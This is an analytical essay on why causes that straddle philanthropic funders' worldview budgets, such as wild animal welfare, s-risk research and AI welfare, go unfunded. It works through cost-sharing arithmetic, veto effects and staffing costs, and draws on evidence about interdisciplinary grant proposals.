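# Orphan causes in philanthropy: why some causes fall between budgets, and what this suggests for funding AI welfare

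## What are worldview buckets, and which causes do not fit them?

Orphan causes fall between the budgets of large philanthropic funders. A funder with billions of dollars cannot easily compare every proposal with every other, so it first divides its money between broad areas, such as global health or farm animals, and then lets specialists choose grants within each area. This division influences which proposals get funded before anyone reads them. Research on the suffering of wild animals, for example, is relevant to several of the usual areas but does not clearly belong to any of them. The same may be true of AI welfare, which covers the interests AI systems may have and the work of investigating and protecting those interests.

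The best-documented case is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and published its earlier posts under that name. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025), which announced the new name, said the organization had helped the two give away over $4 billion. The organization has also explained at unusual length how it divides money, so readers can trace how a single pool of money became several.

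### Why one common measure sends the money to one place

In 2016 Open Philanthropy compared two kinds of giving. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns pressing companies to give up eggs from caged hens could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If this makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each.

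If a year of a hen's life is worth as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They do no good at all if hens do not suffer in any way that matters morally. Even someone who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen year would find that the campaigns do about 100 times as much good per dollar. The two do roughly equal good only if the right ratio is near 10,000, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

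Such verdicts rest on what the 2016 post calls a "worldview", a set of debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview includes moral opinions (such as whether hens matter morally), factual opinions, and opinions about method (such as how far to trust a calculation based mostly on guesses).

The obvious way to handle doubt between worldviews is to give each a probability and take the average. In a 2018 post Open Philanthropy called this the "default approach" and worked through an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. The expected weight of a chicken is then

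50% × 1% + 50% × 0 = 0.5%.

If helping a chicken counts 0.5% as much as helping a human, then, all else equal, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 humans, because it is equivalent to helping 1,500 humans. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens would be worse, because it is equivalent to helping 500.

Once costs are included, a funder who averages across the two views behaves almost like one who is certain of the chicken-friendly view. In the same post's hypothetical example, cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, while health charities need $500 for a comparable improvement to one human year. If a chicken-year has 0.5% of the weight of a human year, a dollar for the chickens is worth five human years and a dollar for health is worth one five-hundredth of a year, a ratio of 2,500 to 1. On these figures, the probability of the chicken-friendly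 view would have to drop from 50% to 0.02%, or one in 5,000, before the two options were equal.

Counting future generations has the same effect on a larger scale. In the 2018 post, the writer estimated a chance of "easily over 10%" of one day accepting that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would suggest. A 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier gives an expected multiplier of a hundred billion, so preventing extinction would far outweigh chicken welfare, just as chicken welfare far outweighed malaria nets.

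### The case for splitting, and its weak points

Open Philanthropy decided not to act on the average. Its most philosophical reason was that the result depends on the unit of measurement. If value is measured in human lives, a chicken is worth either 1% of a unit or nothing, so the average is 0.5% and chickens dominate. If value is measured in chicken lives, a human is worth at most 100 units on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and humans dominate. The same probabilities therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The 2018 post described the first method as more intuitive but gave no clear principle for preferring it. It suggested that the values here may be incommensurable, meaning that no shared scale exists on which to compare them.

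Some people give animals no weight because they distrust explicit calculations with guessed moral weights. Answering them with such a calculation assumes that the method they distrust is sound.

A funder that averages across worldviews would also miss some exceptional opportunities. Suppose someone offers to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, perhaps through a treatment for a rare disease. That is about 1,000 times better than the usual health grant, but by the averaged measure it is still less than half as good as the cage-free work, so the funder turns it down. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for accepting such an offer. It also worried, on practical grounds, that a funder that put everything into animal causes would be useful to few other donors and would have no trained staff in other areas if it changed its mind.

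The 2016 post had argued for spreading money across worldviews because of diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which offers giving opportunities five times as good as each of the rest, and ten times the money in any one place achieves only twice as much. Putting everything behind the best worldview yields 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. But the post acknowledged that this argument fails when one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude, and in the hen example they are. The post also described people with clashing values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They would probably agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on everyone's causes, since the rich party would give up perhaps half of what it could have achieved and the others would benefit enormously.

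So the case for splitting depends heavily on incommensurability, and the funder now more or less accepts this. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current page on the subject, presents moral philosophy as the most compelling reason for the practice. It also says that incommensurability is controversial and that a funder who divides its money this way will not maximise impact by any single standard.

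The 2016 post advised against this policy for people who give $100 or even $100,000 a year, and for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Small donors can back whatever they like best, which is one reason gaps between budgets are mostly a problem for large funders.

### Buckets and bars

A bucket is a budget that a funder reserves for one worldview, with its own measure of success. The 2018 post settled on three main worldviews:

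- The long-termist worldview rates a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview looks at benefits to people that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, and gives animals no weight.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview keeps the short horizon but generally counts fish, birds and mammals at 1% of a human or more.

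Long-termists can also disagree about animals, but Open Philanthropy treated them as one group. It expected to recommend at least half of all capital for long-termist work, about 10% for "straightforward charity" (in practice, GiveWell's recommendations), and at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work. It chose the charity, research and policy allocations more for practical and reputational reasons than on the basis of any of the three worldviews.

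Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing focuses on evidence and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. Global Catastrophic Risk is about preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress is a bet on compounding improvements in discovery and innovation. It was a practical allocation in 2018 and has since become a worldview. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to non-human animals. The funder calls this list "not exhaustive" and has been willing to change it.

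Each bucket also has a bar, which is the minimum good per dollar, by that bucket's own measure, that the funder must expect from a grant before paying for it. The 2018 post announced that staff would stop using a single benchmark and instead compare each grant with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the same bucket.

Open Philanthropy's numerical bar for global health grants required each dollar to create as much value as giving about $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving still uses a minimum of around 2,000x, up from 100x before 2019 and roughly 1,000x later. Work on catastrophic risks has no real equivalent to this bar, because nobody can observe a small fall in the probability of a bioterrorist attack. For such causes, the funder compares grants qualitatively and ranks them against one another.

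In an earlier discussion of the health bar, Open Philanthropy said a single bar across different programmes is attractive because money is in the best places only when the last dollar does equal good in each of them. Nobody can check that condition between buckets, because the buckets have no common unit. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2023) argued that a funder using such buckets may therefore be passing up Pareto improvements, meaning changes that would leave it strictly better off. Trades between worldviews could probably recover them, but Sempere regards such trades as hacks and suspects a deeper fault in the approach. The 2018 post had proposed deals of this kind, but described its ideas about how to identify them as quite unsettled.

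Other funders divide causes in similar ways, whether or not they call the divisions worldviews. EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), runs separate funds for animal welfare, global health and development, transformative AI, and the movement's own infrastructure. The research organisation Rethink Priorities set up its Cross-Cause Fund to look across areas, but it too passes money to separate funds for global health, animals and global catastrophic risks. A project that fits poorly into one funder's categories is therefore likely to fit poorly into another's.

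### Three ways of not fitting

A straddling cause is one whose value is spread over several worldviews. An orphan cause is a straddling or borderline cause that no bucket's staff treat as their own. It may still receive the occasional grant, but it lacks a specialist whose job is to find good projects in it and a budget for that specialist to spend.

A cause can fail to fit the buckets because its benefits are split between them. It can also be a doubtful fit for a single bucket, when staff accept the bucket's general aim but are unsure that this work serves it. Or there may be no bucket for the worldview under which the cause would be highly valuable.

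Better evidence might move a cause from the edge of a bucket to its middle, but no amount of evidence about shrimp will create a budget for a worldview that the funder has declined to back. A funder may also have good reasons to leave a cause where it is. According to the 2016 post, a cause benefits hugely from having one full-time staff member and one to three others who follow it closely enough to give informed feedback. A small field with few strong projects may not justify that much staff time.

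Four causes illustrate the problem.

**Wild animal welfare** concerns the lives of animals outside human care, including harm from hunger, disease and natural disasters. *Big List of Cause Candidates* (Sempere, 2020) mentions one product of the field, a protocol for helping animals during and after fires.

**Invertebrate welfare** covers farmed and wild animals such as shrimps and insects. Sempere lists it separately and quotes an analysis that found it worth prioritising.

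**S-risk research** studies suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. It aims to find out how such suffering could come about and what people could do now to make it less likely.

**AI welfare** work studies whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally, and what people should do if they might. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, sought projects on these questions, including whether AI systems might be able to feel and what moral and legal standing they should have.

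Wild animals fall within an animal-inclusive worldview, but Open Philanthropy expected in 2018 that money for that worldview would go mostly to farm animals. When it gave $200,000 to New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program in 2024, it filed the grant under Farm Animal Welfare. That same year, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of sub-causes. Much of the work on wild animal welfare is also basic research that may take decades to help many animals, and funders with a short time horizon don't count those later benefits.

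Invertebrates are a simpler case. The 2018 definition names fish, birds and mammals but doesn't mention shrimps or insects, so the question is whether shrimps and insects are moral patients (beings whose interests count for their own sake) and, if so, how much they count.

S-risks did not fit because preventing them calls for a different standard of success. Open Philanthropy's long-termist standard was the chance of civilisation reaching an enlightened, empowered and robust state. It had no bucket for the view that the chief aim should be to avert a vast future full of suffering. The 2018 post discusses this aim but describes it as "a much narrower target to hit" than reducing the odds of extinction. That is a practical reason not to fund the work, and a reasonable one if the judgement is right.

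AI welfare has each of these difficulties to some degree. Work on it could do good in the near term, if systems already in use have interests, and in the long term, if such systems become very numerous. It is uncertain whether any AI system is a moral patient. The Animal-Inclusive worldview is defined by its concern for beings other than humans, but Coefficient Giving's description of it mentions only animals.

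The table sorts the four causes accordingly. The sorting is an inference from how the funder describes its worldviews.

| Cause | Value spread over several buckets | Doubtful edge of one bucket | Worldview without a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal welfare | Yes | In part | No |
| Invertebrate welfare | No | Yes | No |
| S-risk research | No | In part | Yes |
| AI welfare | Yes | Yes | In part |

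## How can several budgets value a cause and none fund it?

A project that fits no programme well could still get a grant if the staff of three programmes each saw some good in it and agreed to pay for it together. There are at least five reasons why they might not. Some follow from arithmetic alone and would hold even if everyone had the best intentions. Others depend on how busy people with separate budgets behave, and there is less public evidence for those.

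### Each budget counts only part of the value

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a $1 million project would vaccinate poultry against bird flu. It would spare hens an illness, protect the families who keep them and slightly lower the chance of a human pandemic. The funder has separate budgets for global health, animals and catastrophic risks, and the staff of each judge the project only by their own measure.

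What matters to each team is how the project compares with its bar. Write *v* for the good the project does per dollar, by the bucket's own measure, and *b* for the bucket's bar. The relative score is then

r = v / b.

A relative score of 1 means that a dollar for the project does as much good as the last dollar the bucket would otherwise spend. Coefficient Giving's health bar is around 2,000x, so a project rated at 1,000x would score 0.5.

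Suppose the vaccine project scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for animals and 0.3 for catastrophic risks. Each team is right to spend its own budget elsewhere. At the health team's bar, $1 million would do twice as much for health. The animal team can do two and a half times as much for animals with the same money, and the catastrophic-risk team can do more than three times as much to reduce catastrophic risks.

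The buckets could split the bill in proportion to their scores, which add up to 1.2. The last column of the table shows the whole project's value to each bucket, measured as the amount of money that would do the same good at that bucket's bar.

| Bucket | Relative score | Share of the cost | Worth of the project to the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 0.5 | $417,000 | $500,000 |
| Animals | 0.4 | $333,000 | $400,000 |
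| Catastrophic risks | 0.3 | $250,000 | $300,000 |

Every bucket gets 20% more than it gives up, from a project that all three teams had good reason to reject.

The general condition takes a few lines. Let the project cost C, and let bucket *i* pay the amount c_i. At its bar, that money would have done c_i × b_i of good. The whole project does C × v_i by the same measure, which equals C × r_i × b_i. So the bucket comes out no worse as long as

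c_i ≤ r_i × C.

The payments have to add up to C. If every bucket stays within its limit, the payments total at most C times the sum of the scores, so the scores must sum to at least 1. Conversely, when the scores sum to 1 or more, splitting C in proportion to them keeps every bucket within its limit.

Each relative score divides one quantity by another in the same unit, so the unit cancels. The health team could count in years or minutes without changing the result, and nobody had to decide how many hens are worth one human. The funder has separate buckets mainly because worldviews may share no common scale, but even if they don't share one, that is no reason against sharing the cost of a project.

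Economists use the same test for public goods such as street lighting, which is worth providing if the amounts residents would each pay add up to at least its cost. Charging each party according to its benefit is close to what the economist Erik Lindahl proposed for taxes in 1919. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) applies the idea to donors who coordinate their giving, including cases where a charity can use only a limited amount of money. *Coordinating Monetary Contributions in Participatory Budgeting* (2022) considers neighbouring towns that might jointly fund projects useful to all their residents.

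Donors miss such chances partly because nobody asks them which organisations they would support besides their first choice. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Funding Public Projects* that people who give independently tend not to notice their shared interest in the same charities, though coordination could benefit all of them. Their example is an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice. More than 10 million people took part in 2017, and each named one recipient, although most would presumably have been happy with several. If each person listed more of the organisations they approved of, the government could probably divide the money so that more of it went to organisations on each taxpayer's list.

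The possible gain grows with the number of parties. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can spend their galaxy's resources on something only they value or on something everyone values, and each values the private option a thousand times as much. In the terms used here, the shared good has a relative score of 0.001 for each person, so nobody funds it alone. But a million such scores add up to 1,000, so if everyone switches, each person gets a thousand times as much value by their own standard. A funder with four buckets has far less to gain. If the project scores below 1 in each bucket, the scores sum to less than 4, so sharing the cost is always less than four times as good as making the usual grants.

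There is some evidence of partial counting at a real funder. *New Grantmaking Program* (Robinson, 2022) explains why Open Philanthropy supported Founders Pledge, a group that encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity. Founders Pledge raises money for many kinds of charities, including ones aimed at the long-term future. Its effect on charities in the health and wellbeing portfolio was enough on its own to make it a strong opportunity, so the partial count didn't prevent it from being funded. A group that raised the same total but spread it more evenly across causes could have failed the same test.

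Open Philanthropy has also counted a grant's value to more than one budget. In 2018 it said it had funded research that was among its best opportunities in biosecurity and also contributed a lot to the goals of its science programme, and that it would like to serve several allocations at once where possible. It is less clear whether it would have funded a grant that was too weak for either budget alone but worth making for its combined value to both.

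A project can also lose its place in a budget without changing, because the funder raises its bar. According to Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, the funder used cash transfers to people in extreme poverty as its bar in its early years. A health project rated at 500x would have scored 5 against that early bar of 100x, but only 0.5 against the later bar of roughly 1,000x. The health team would have funded it alone under the early bar, but under the later one the project would also need money from other programmes, which may never have heard of it.

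### Every team has a veto

Under a strictest-bar rule, a project that touches several buckets must meet the bar for every one. The rule may be a written policy or just what tends to happen in practice.

Suppose three programmes each approve 40% of the projects they review, and their judgements are independent. The share of projects that pass all three reviews is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

The share that pass at least one is

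1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 78.4%.

With the same proposals and reviewers, a project is about 12 times as likely to succeed if one yes is enough than if all three reviewers must say yes. Real reviewers will agree more often than independent ones would, since a badly run project looks bad to everyone, which narrows the gap. If the three always agreed, the chance of success would be 40% under either rule.

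The strictest-bar rule is harsher than partial counting. It rejects a project that scores 3 with one team and 0.9 with the other two, even though the project is an excellent buy for the first team, which should pay the whole bill.

Britain's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has a policy designed to avoid this problem. UKRI contains seven research councils, and many proposals involve more than one. According to UKRI's *Get support for your project*, applicants must submit such a proposal to a single lead council, which picks reviewers from the relevant fields. Another council counts as involved if at least 10% of the proposal lies in its area, and it can suggest reviewers, but it does not run a second review. One stated purpose is to avoid the "double jeopardy" of parallel processes. However, the lead council must account for at least 51% of the subject matter, so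 a proposal that divides evenly among three councils has no obvious lead. Other researchers have studied whether reviewers mark down proposals involving several councils even when there is a single panel.

Open Philanthropy has not published a strictest-bar rule. The closest thing is Robinson's statement about its two programmes for building the effective altruism community, one for health and wellbeing and one for the long-term future. Robinson wrote that they would operate independently but might co-fund a grant with a strong case under both frameworks. Either programme could still fund a project alone, so neither has a veto. But the condition seems oddly placed, because a project with a strong case under both frameworks could get its money from either programme. Projects that need both funders would score something like 0.6 under each framework, and it is doubtful that anyone would call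 that a strong case under both.

A veto can also arise without any policy. For example, a health specialist might receive a proposal about wild animals and forward it to the animal team. The animal team might suggest the long-term team because most of the benefits are decades away, and the long-term team might reply that animals are not really its subject. Everyone has applied a normal standard in good faith. This is a guess about how a project that straddles budgets might fail, and there is no public record of it happening in exactly this way.

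### One measure for the whole long term

A cause may also end up without its own bucket when the funder first draws the boundaries. In 2018 Open Philanthropy asked whether animals count for much and whether to judge grants by their effect on the long-term future. Answering yes or no to each question gives four worldviews, and the funder thought all four deserved serious consideration. It kept the two near-term views separate but treated the two long-term views as almost the same, because it expected both to lead to much the same grants. A single measure, the odds of an enlightened, empowered and robust civilisation, would work for both.

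This merger does little harm to much of the work the funder had in mind. A pandemic that ends civilisation is a disaster whether or not animals matter. But the merger disadvantages work that is valuable mainly if non-humans count, such as research on how a future civilisation might treat wild animals or sentient machines.

Suppose a project of this kind scores 2 on the long-term view that includes animals and 0.1 on the one that includes only humans. If each view had its own bucket, the project would get funding from the animal-inclusive one. In a merged bucket that gave the two views equal weight, it would score 1.05, just enough to be funded. But in a merged bucket that counts only what both views agree on, it would score 0.1 and go unfunded. So the merger is less of a problem than the measure that came with it.

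The single measure is defensible because an enlightened civilisation would presumably find out which beings can suffer and treat them well. Anything that makes such a civilisation more likely therefore also helps animals, without today's funders having to guess at their interests. This defence depends on people being able to correct their mistakes later, so it is weaker if bad treatment of some kind of being could become entrenched before anyone is enlightened enough to object.

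Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, thinks the current boundaries between causes are in the wrong places. For example, pain relief for human fetuses is officially a human cause, but intuitively it belongs with animal welfare, because its whole purpose is to reduce suffering. Chappell would replace the usual categories with "pure suffering reduction", "reliable global capacity growth" and "high-impact long-shots". Health charities would then qualify mainly because healthy people go on to do useful things.

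The new scheme would put funding for other causes at risk. Fetal anaesthesia and end-of-life care would have to compete with animal welfare, which Chappell accepts is a higher bar. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a bucket for capacity growth would be very different from today's health grants, since it would favour people with the best prospects of contributing and might drop work aimed at extreme poverty. S-risk research would probably straddle two of Chappell's buckets, because it is a long shot at reducing suffering, and any other set of buckets would also leave some causes straddling them.

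### A small field cannot pay for its own specialist

A funder has to pay someone to find projects, read proposals and notice when a grantee is in trouble. This costs roughly the same whether the field has five fundable projects or fifty.

Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year and finds projects with an average relative score of 1.2. Each dollar spent on those projects is worth 20 cents more than a dollar spent on the bucket's usual grants. If the field can absorb $1 million a year, the gain is $200,000, which is less than the specialist costs. The field has to absorb $1.5 million a year to break even, and at $5 million the gain reaches $1 million. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show how a field can consist entirely of projects that beat the bar and still not be worth entering.

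Causes that straddle several programmes are harder to staff. If the health, animal and long-term programmes each need an expert to judge their part of the value, the funder pays three salaries to assess one small field. One shared expert would be cheaper, but one programme would then have to employ someone who spends much of their time on benefits it does not count.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy estimated that being a "major player" in some policy causes might take about $20 million a year, though it thought smaller budgets could do significant work in others. Robinson's post gives a clearer example of the effect of a missing specialist. Open Philanthropy believed that many community projects already exceeded its health and wellbeing bar but did not fit the existing long-term programme. It had funded a few, but many had to wait for a programme officer whose job was to look for them, and who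 would have at least $10 million to allocate in the first year.

Donors' attention is also limited. In 2024, Open Philanthropy expected to apply a higher bar to grants that might require Good Ventures' attention. A small field that is strange or contentious can take up a lot of attention for each dollar it receives.

Existing causes have a further advantage. Open Philanthropy gave its specialists fairly stable annual budgets, because the person who understands a grant usually does not understand the alternatives in other causes, and comparing every grant with everything else would be impractical. It expected to stay in causes where it had built up knowledge and contacts, even if another cause looked slightly better in the abstract, and to phase in large changes over several years. This stability lets grantees hire and plan. As a result, however, an established programme with an average score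 of 1.05 may keep its specialist while a new field at 1.15 never gets one.

The same 2018 post also contains a counterargument. The first money spent on a cause might itself be one of the exceptional opportunities the funder did not want to miss, if it is just enough to hire someone, search the field and fund the very best work. The post called this highly debatable in any specific case. If it is right, a new specialist would achieve the most in a field that has none, and the break-even sum above is too pessimistic because it assumes the specialist would find only average projects.

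### Each budget waits for another to pay

In the cases so far, no bucket has enough reason to pay for the project alone. A project can also go unfunded when two buckets would each be willing to pay for all of it.

Suppose a $1 million project scores 1.5 for health and 1.3 for animals, where 1 is each team's bar for funding. If the health team pays, it gets the equivalent of $1.5 million. If the animal team pays, the health team gets the same $1.5 million and can still spend its own $1 million at its bar, for a total of $2.5 million. The animal team gets $1.3 million if it pays and $2.3 million if the health team does. Each team therefore has a reason to understate its interest. If both hold out, each is left with $1 million, whereas splitting the cost evenly would have given the health team $2 million and the animal team $1.8 million.

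*Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes how GiveWell faced this problem in 2014. A donor had told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor preferred up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on the donor's plan, it would have recommended $1 million less to other donors, and the gift would have added nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million. The two sides settled on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million.

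GiveWell thought that two donors who would each fill the same funding gap should ideally be open about it and pay half each. According to Open Philanthropy's published notes from a 2016 conversation, the economist S. Nageeb Ali had not come across this kind of split before but considered it defensible, partly because it does not require talks with every donor.

A cleverer formula for dividing the money would not remove donors' temptation to hold back. Brandl and colleagues study a rule that picks the division with the highest product of the donors' benefits, weighting each donor by the size of their contribution. No donor's money goes to a project that the donor finds worthless. The rule is also efficient, meaning that no other division could make one donor better off without making another worse off. Yet donors can still gain by pretending to like popular projects less than they do, so that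 the rule sends more money to their other favourites. An older theorem by Aanund Hylland implies that every efficient rule has this weakness, unless it lets one participant decide everything.

A single foundation has someone who can decide for all its programmes. The people behind Good Ventures, for example, have the final say on how much each bucket gets, and they could tell two programmes to share a cost. Separate foundations have no such person, so waiting for someone else to pay is probably a bigger problem between foundations than within one. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy's programmes have done this to each other, but Brandl and colleagues mention that in 2017 it asked academics for better ways to combine its staff's views and to coordinate giving between foundations.

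### Sempere's case for trading

Sempere criticizes separate buckets for a related kind of waste. Each year's grants imply something about how much a funder values one kind of good compared with another. Sempere shows that if every area gets a fixed amount each year, the values implied by one year's grants can contradict those implied by the next.

Suppose one more dollar would buy 10 units of good in health or 2 in animal welfare this year, and 4 in health or 5 in animal welfare next year, with each area counting good in its own way. The funder moves a dollar from animal welfare to health this year and moves one back next year. Health gains 10 units and then loses 4, while animal welfare loses 2 and then gains 5. Both areas end up ahead, and neither spends more over the two years than it would have without the trade.

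One commenter on the post replied that the fixed yearly amounts cause the problem, and that it would appear even with one worldview. This seems correct. In the example, the funder could spend a dollar of next year's health money now and save a dollar of this year's animal money for later. The gains are again 6 units and 3 units, and no money moves between the buckets. Open Philanthropy's last-dollar test already allows some of this, because it compares a grant with what the same bucket could do with the money later.

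Saving and borrowing do not help an orphan cause, however. A project that scores 0.5 in the health bucket because the rest of its value lies elsewhere will still score 0.5 next year. The only remedy is for the other buckets to contribute. So Sempere's general point, that separate buckets leave mutually beneficial deals unmade, holds up better for joint purchases than for the yearly swings in the original argument.

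Most of the deals that Open Philanthropy considered in 2018 would have moved money between buckets in response to new information, rather than pooling money from two buckets to fund something that neither would fund alone. In one deal, long-term buckets would receive more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse turned out to be above some level, and near-term buckets would receive more if it was below another level.

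Trading also has dangers. The commenter who blamed the fixed yearly amounts favours some trade, but imagines supporters of a worldview focused on AI risk becoming more alarmed every year. They keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and promise to repay the money once they calm down, which may never happen. Separate budgets exist partly to protect one worldview in case another is badly wrong. Another comment points out that animal charities could hardly operate if their funding jumped between $100 million, $20 million and $300 million from year to year. Sempere agreed and suggested rebalancing every few years. Neither problem is serious when budgets share the cost of a single grant, because each pays a known sum once and gets something it values in return.

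Sempere would prefer to replace bargaining with estimates of how much a good outcome in one area is worth in terms of another. Under bargaining, those values would depend on who negotiates well. But Sempere concedes that nobody can yet make the estimates. Methods are fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animal welfare, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Anyone who doubts that a common scale exists will also doubt that more research will find it. The relative-score test needs much less information, because each team has to know only its own bar and its own view of the project.

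Coefficient Giving has no numerical bar for catastrophic risks, so its staff could not actually produce the score of 0.3 in the vaccine example. They could say that the project ranks well below their usual grants, and perhaps how much they would contribute if someone else paid the rest.

### When no budget is the right answer

A cause that many people value slightly may still be rightly rejected, because the total value can be too small to justify the cost. If the vaccine project scored 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the three buckets should pay at most $300,000, $300,000 and $200,000. That leaves the project $200,000 short, and however the teams divide the bill, at least one of them would do better to spend its share elsewhere.

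Cost-sharing also can't help a cause that has value in only one bucket. If shrimp welfare scored 0.6 with the animal team and nothing with anyone else, the sum would be 0.6, and the useful debate would be whether 0.6 is correct. The sum also includes only worldviews that have money to spend. If a project looks excellent to people whose top priority is preventing suffering, a funder with no bucket for that worldview gives it no credit for this. The funder can be right to reject the project by its own standards, even if that is a serious mistake by theirs.

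Small errors matter too. If every team overestimates its part by 20%, a project with a true sum of 0.9 appears to reach 1.08. Overestimates are a risk for straddling causes because a team that pays a quarter of the bill has less reason to check the figures than one that pays all of it, and the causes' advocates can add another speculative benefit for each bucket they approach.

Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose a vaccine project scores 0.6 with the health team and 0.6 with the science team. The scores sum to 1.2, so splitting the cost evenly looks like a good deal for both. But if both scores count the same lives, the $1 million they spend together does only as much good as $600,000 would at the bar. If each team instead spent its $500,000 on its usual grants, together they would save as many lives as $1 million does at the bar. The split looks attractive only because each team ignores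 the lives that the other's money would have saved.

The simple condition therefore assumes that each bucket's usual grants are worth nothing to the others. If two buckets have exactly the same aim, they are really one bucket, and the project must score 1 by that shared measure. Most real cases lie in between. Preventing a pandemic saves people alive now and may also protect future generations, so a fair sum would count the present lives once and the future ones separately. It would also subtract whatever each team loses when the other's usual grants shrink.

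Finally, a programme that is good under one worldview may be harmful under another. Imagine a programme that gives hens to poor families. It scores 1.2 for health and wellbeing because it raises incomes, and −0.4 for animals because more hens will live in bad conditions, for a total of 0.8. On a $1 million programme, the health team gains the equivalent of $1.2 million but would have to spend $1.4 million to fund the programme and compensate the animal team, so the funder should reject it. If the health score were 1.6, the health team could pay that compensation and still come out ahead, but the deal would leave both teams better off only if the animal team actually received the money. With separate buckets, the health team would probably fund the programme in either case, because its measure does not include the harm to hens.

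## Are proposals that span categories penalised elsewhere?

Foundations rarely publish the proposals they reject, so outsiders cannot count how many fell between budgets. Public research funders keep better records. Many sort applications by discipline, much as a foundation sorts them by cause, and at least one has let researchers analyse every application, including those it rejected.

### Interdisciplinary grant proposals

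That funder is the Australian Research Council, whose Discovery Programme funds basic research in all fields and accepts about 15–20% of applications. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted between 2010 and 2014.

Applicants choose from 1,238 field codes and give each chosen code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0 to 1 with a formula ecologists use to measure species diversity in an area. A proposal with a single code scores 0. The score rises as the work is divided more evenly between fields, and as the fields become less closely related. A project that joins biology and art therefore scores higher than one that joins biochemistry and genetics.

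The higher the score, the lower the chance of getting a grant. If *p* is that chance, the fitted equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.355 − 0.403 × score.

This gives a single-field proposal a 20.5% chance, a proposal halfway up the scale 17.4%, and one at the top 14.7%. The most interdisciplinary proposals are therefore at a real disadvantage, but they still have nearly three quarters of the chance of a single-field proposal.

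Bromham and colleagues checked several explanations other than a penalty for spanning fields. Nearly all fields did worse as the score rose, whereas if weak fields were simply lowering their partners' success rates, strong fields would lose from collaboration and weak ones would gain. The pattern also held after they accounted for the type of university. Team size could not explain it either, since proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better.

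The paper had no independent measure of proposal quality, however, so its data cannot separate two possible explanations, both of which it discusses. Reviewers may judge unfamiliar combinations unfairly, or the proposals may be weaker on average, perhaps because people from distant fields need time to develop a shared language.

How evenly a proposal was divided between fields and how far apart those fields were both affected its chance of success. Partial counting would predict the effect of evenness. But a reviewer from any one field would also understand less of an evenly divided project, so the finding doesn't show whether partial counting or reviewers' limited understanding explains the effect.

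### A funder without disciplinary panels

A funder that reviews differently can help show whether the trouble lies in the proposals or in the reviewing. COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) supports research networks that span several countries. It puts all proposals into one pool rather than dividing them among panels for separate disciplines. Applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise.

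Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers of 1,928 COST proposals from five calls between 2015 and 2017. Interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect on the evaluations. The effect did not vary with the scientific field or the reviewers' expertise, and the study found no sign of "turf wars" between disciplines.

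Seeber's plain-language account, *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* (2022), describes a problem that proposals spanning two fields may face at funders other than COST, which avoids it. A proposal that combines physics and chemistry has to go to one of the two panels, where it competes with proposals that match that panel's usual aims and methods.

The comparison with Australia is suggestive at best. COST pays for networks, and breadth may help a network even if it hurts a research project. Neither study put the same proposals through both systems. Seeber leaves open whether a panel-free process would work as well for individual researchers, small teams or national funders.

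Kristin Oxley observed grant panels and interviewed their members at a wide variety of funding organisations for *Partial and particularistic* (Oxley, 2025). Individual assessments tended to be partial and to lean towards "cognitive particularism", which roughly means favouring work that resembles one's own. Panel discussion could reinforce these tendencies. The study is exploratory and doesn't estimate how many good proposals fail as a result, but it suggests that something like partial counting can happen within a single committee, even without separate budgets.

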